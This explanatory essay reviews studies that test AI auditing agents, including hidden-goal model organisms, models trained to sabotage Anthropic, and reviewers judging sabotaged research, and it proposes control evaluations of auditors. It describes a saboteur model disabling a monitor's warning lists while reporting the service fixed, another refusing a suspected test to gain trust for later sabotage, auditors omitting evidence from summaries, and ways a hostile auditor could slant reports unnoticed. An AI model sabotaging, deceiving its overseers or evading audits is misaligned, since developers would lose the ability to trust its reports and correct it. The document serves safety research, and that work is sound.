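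Anthropic announced three auditing agents in July 2025 and used them to help audit its Claude 4 models. An investigator agent searched for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic had earlier set this challenge for four human teams, and three had succeeded. A single investigator found the goal in 13% of runs, and tended to stick to its early hypotheses. When many investigators worked in parallel and the system combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. An evaluation agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A red-teaming agent held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

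Such audits soon became common. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, and *Gram* (2026) describes a similar system that Google DeepMind built for Gemini.

### How often an auditing agent finds a known flaw

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 model organisms for testing auditing agents. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess.

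The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe, it kept a research log and a list of suspected flaws, which it had to narrow to at most ten at the end. A run succeeded if any flaw on the final list captured the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
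|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Large batches of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Large batches of chats in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Large batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools took the target out of its usual role. A model that has learned to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. For example, when the model that praised Anthropic staff wrote messages as a user, it said it worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the target treated users who said this and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

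These batches helped the agent because a second model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have given the target raw text to continue, it never did. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent that uses it.

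Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where most tools did worse than plain conversation. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model whose flaw developed naturally. Flaws that researchers plant by narrow training may be easier to find than natural ones. On the other hand, a current frontier model would probably investigate much better than Haiku 4.5.

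These rates are weak evidence for whether to believe an auditor's verdict. Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting all of them. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient. Haiku 4.5 wasn't given the list of 14 behaviours, but an agent that had it could guess any ten without questioning the target and be right 71% of the time, which is higher than the success rate with the best tool.

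### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein and colleagues tested something closer to a release decision. They ran a light version of Anthropic's pre-deployment audit on five models, all derived from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of the company. Two were benign. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic by training on transcripts of a model that was following instructions to do so. The researchers removed those instructions and the model's private planning from the transcripts before training. The instructions had called for subtle sabotage in two cases and as much damage as possible in the third.

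None of the three had learned to hide from an audit. In one scenario, a saboteur had to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs that the service searched for and said it was fixed.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. However, in one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false and misleading report.

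Working alone, the auditing agent exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It had found the evidence against the other two and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But it left these cases out of its overall summary, and the two subtle saboteurs' average scores were no worse than the benign models'. Treutlein and colleagues think the sabotage may have got lost among many other instances of erratic behaviour, which all five models showed.

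An average can hide sabotage. Suppose an agent produces 2,000 transcripts of one model. Ten contain open sabotage and score 10 out of 10 for misbehaviour, and the rest score 2. The sabotage raises the average only from 2 to 2.04, and a slightly erratic benign model could easily score higher. Someone who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts will probably see most of the sabotage. Bowman worked in much this way, and found a score for bizarre behaviour especially useful.

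Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less than any of the five.

The counts are too small to establish a detection rate.

| Result | Count | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and the agent identify a saboteur | 3 of 3 | about 29% to 100% |
| The agent alone identifies a saboteur | 1 of 3 | about 1% to 91% |
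| Bowman and the agent accuse a benign model | 0 of 2 | 0% to about 84% |

A perfect record would need to include at least 17 saboteurs for the lower end of the interval to pass 80%. The first two intervals overlap so much that the counts alone don't show that adding a person helps. The transcripts are better evidence that it does, because Bowman found incriminating ones that the agent had flagged but left out of its summary.

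A larger sample of the same kind would still leave out the saboteurs that matter most. A model that only made subtle mistakes would produce no incriminating transcript, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. A saboteur might also recognise the audit. One of the three saboteurs wondered whether a suspicious request was a test, noted that refusing might earn it trust for later sabotage, and refused. It was exposed only because it wrote down this reasoning.

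### Why an auditor is harder to test than a monitor

Evaluators can test a monitor by showing it sabotage and checking whether it raises a flag. An auditor chooses its own scenarios, so if it never builds one in which a flaw would appear, the judge has nothing to score.

Experiments by Slater and colleagues show how much an auditor's background material can affect its results. They measured how often coding models used illegitimate workarounds on impossible tasks, and changed only the material that the auditor received. In one pairing of auditor and target, transcripts from a related benchmark raised the target's average score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. In another, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The target models stayed the same, so an auditor could keep a score low through choices that look reasonable.

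A failed audit can also look like one that found nothing. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so none of them took effect, yet the run received a score at the clean end of the scale. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in business software, describes an auditing agent that returned 97 of 100 reports in the correct format but judged only 18 of the 44 records with planted faults to be risky. The agent's tool-use log showed that it had skipped the investigation.

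Scoring an open-ended investigation is difficult even when the tester has planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models kept whatever oddities the original model had. If an auditor reports a problem that nobody planted, someone has to investigate whether the problem is real or a false alarm.

An auditor's errors also influence a single decision more. Anthropic's alignment summary for Mythos 5.1 opens with the automated audit, which found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5. The summary also draws on monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic, but a reader who sees a reassuring audit first will probably interpret the other evidence more favourably.

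### What a control evaluation of an auditor would measure

In a control evaluation of an auditor, the red team would direct the auditing agent, and the blue team would be responsible for the reviewers and checks that its report must pass before the audited model is released. The test needs target models with and without planted flaws. It also needs both normal reports from the agent and reports that the red team has slanted, and the reviewers must not know which kind they have.

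| | Target with a planted flaw | Clean target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working normally | How often does it miss the flaw? | How often does it raise a false alarm? |
| Agent under the red team's direction | How often do reviewers accept a false clean report? | How often do reviewers accept a false accusation? |

The top row measures competence, and the bottom row measures whether the process still works when the auditor is hostile. Without the top row, reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting every report.

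Missed flaws are the easiest to count, but the choice of targets matters. AuditBench had a Claude model investigate models built on Llama, whereas Anthropic needs to know how well Claude investigates Claude. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering for this case. Let γ be the chance that a flaw falls into a blind spot which the auditors share with the target, and let q be the chance that an auditor misses it for some other reason. With k such auditors working independently,

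P(every auditor misses the flaw) = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Suppose, for illustration, that all the auditors share blind spots that hide 20% of flaws (γ), and that each auditor independently misses 30% of the rest (q). One auditor then misses 44% of flaws and three together miss about 22%, but adding more can never bring the figure below 20%. Tests on another developer's models may not reveal these shared blind spots, so some of the planted flaws have to be in models from the auditor's own family.

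*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a small test of AI auditors. Its usual auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, came from the same model family as two of the agents whose work it audited. The researchers therefore gave five runs with known cheating to auditors from three families, and every auditor caught the cheating in all five. This is good evidence that the auditors can catch conspicuous cheating, but five runs provide little evidence about subtler flaws.

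False alarms need a separate count because an auditor can always catch more flaws by accusing more models. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to state the detection rate and the false alarm rate together wherever both have been measured. People also checked 15 reports sampled from the main experiments in *Automating ML for Science* and agreed with all of them, but by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 20%.

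To measure whether a report is faithful to the transcripts, the tester has to check that each claim in the report traces back to a transcript that supports it. In *EAIR*, 21 of the agent's 28 findings had references that a reader could follow to the evidence. The tester also has to check that the report covers every serious transcript. Treutlein and colleagues' agent would have failed this second check on two saboteurs, even if everything in its summary was true.

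Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol would make some omissions visible by requiring every record that supports a conclusion to state whether the observation finished, which cases it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. The run in which the auditor's commands never took effect would then count as unfinished instead of clean.

A dishonest auditor could lie in such a statement, so something other than the auditor should keep the record. *Hearsay* (2026) tested models on records that an agent's own software had written. The best model missed half of the alterations, and the two models that named faults most often couldn't tell what the software had omitted. A second record kept by a separate program exposed both omissions and inventions.

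### Whether reviewers would notice a slanted report

Shenoy and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. An expert researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with sabotage meant to change the main conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five human auditors made 104 attempts to tell which versions were honest. They had the complete record, AI help and 90 minutes of working time, and they could rerun the code.

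The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged versions from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the auditor was more suspicious of the sabotaged version 59% of the time. The auditors fully identified what the researcher had done in only 17% of their opportunities. For 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage, no auditor identified what had been done even partially.

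Auditors who objected whenever their suspicion reached 54% would have caught 51% of the sabotaged versions and objected to 31% of the honest ones. Suppose that human reviewers do equally well with an auditing agent's reports, and that a developer sees a 10% chance that a clean report is deliberately false. A reviewer's acceptance of the report would lower that chance only to about 7%, which is about half a bit of evidence in Kaur's units.

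Reviewers might be better at catching sabotage in audits than in research. A single incriminating transcript can be enough to show that a model is misaligned, and Bowman found several in two hours. The saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study had also seen the honest results before starting on the sabotaged version, an advantage that a model may lack. But Bowman was reading the work of an agent that wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and a hostile auditor could avoid producing such transcripts.

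AI reviewers may be better than human ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified about 32% of the acts of sabotage, even though it couldn't run any experiments. On average it was also better than the human reviewers at telling sabotaged versions from honest ones, although the study was too small to rule out chance. A developer that used such a reviewer would again be relying on an untrusted model to judge the test.

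No published study appears to have measured all of this for one auditing agent. The existing ones each cover a part.

| Study | Missed flaws | False alarms | Faithfulness of the report | Reviewers against a deliberate deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models | No | No | No |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 saboteurs | 2 benign models | Lost evidence noticed afterwards | No |
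| *Automating ML for Science* | 5 runs with cheating | 15 sampled reports | People checked 30 reports | No |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 12 sabotaged versions | 10 honest versions | No | Yes, but the deceiver was a human researcher |

Lynch and colleagues found auditing agents attaching false labels without being told to, but they didn't test whether reviewers would notice. In the missing experiment, a red team would make an auditing agent clear a flawed model, and the experimenters would count how many reviewers agreed. Until a developer runs this experiment, any claim that reviewers would catch a false report rests on little more than confidence in those reviewers.

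### Letting the agent propose leads

A developer can avoid depending on an agent's verdict by asking it only for leads, such as suspicious transcripts or questions to put to the target, which people then follow up. Bowman's audit worked partly like this. Shenoy and colleagues' results also support this approach, because different auditors noticed different things. On a scale where 100% means that every act of sabotage was fully identified, one human audit scored 21.9% on average, and the best findings from two audits scored 33.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol identified two acts of sabotage that no human had noticed. These gains depend on someone being able to tell the correct leads from the wrong ones.

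In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI agents, one of which suggested questions to try. With the agents' help, people tried an average of 3.3 different strategies instead of 2.5, and the share of attempts they judged successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Twenty-one of the 71 used none of the suggested questions.

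People were much less independent when an agent offered a finished judgement. One agent flagged possible failures, and people chose the same failure category as the agent in 264 of 275 cases. Another drafted the reports, and people submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. The agents may often have been right, but the study had no independent answers to check them against. One participant said that with the AI's help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

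Leads can also narrow a search. Six of Park and colleagues' participants said the suggestions had shaped the questions they later wrote themselves. Similarly, when the investigator in AuditBench read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual and missed some behaviours that it normally found. An agent trying to protect a flawed model could exploit this by distracting people with harmless oddities.

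A control evaluation of this smaller role can use people without AI help as a baseline. In the invented example below, three similar groups search for the same 20 planted flaws.

| Who proposes leads | Flaws that people find |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 of 20 |
| The agent, working normally | 14 of 20 |
| The agent, under the red team's direction | 5 of 20 |

An honest agent adds six discoveries, and a hostile one leads to three fewer. The company could reduce that loss by having people investigate on their own before they see any leads. It would lose the protection if it gave people less time because the agent performed well, since the baseline of eight depends on people still doing a full search.

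People who use audit results already want tests of the agents that produce them. Park and colleagues interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who asked when an agent had last learned new attack strategies and whether its questions were varied enough. One said of people in the field, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The sample is small, and the practitioners worried mainly about agents that were out of date, repetitive or unable to detect their own model's faults, not about agents that deceive.

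They also wanted to be able to replay a successful attack after a repair. Replaying also helps when the auditor is untrusted, because anyone who can rerun a scenario doesn't have to take the auditor's word for what happened in it. Rerunning can't reveal a scenario the auditor never tried, so people should write some of the seeds themselves and hide them from the auditor until the audit begins.
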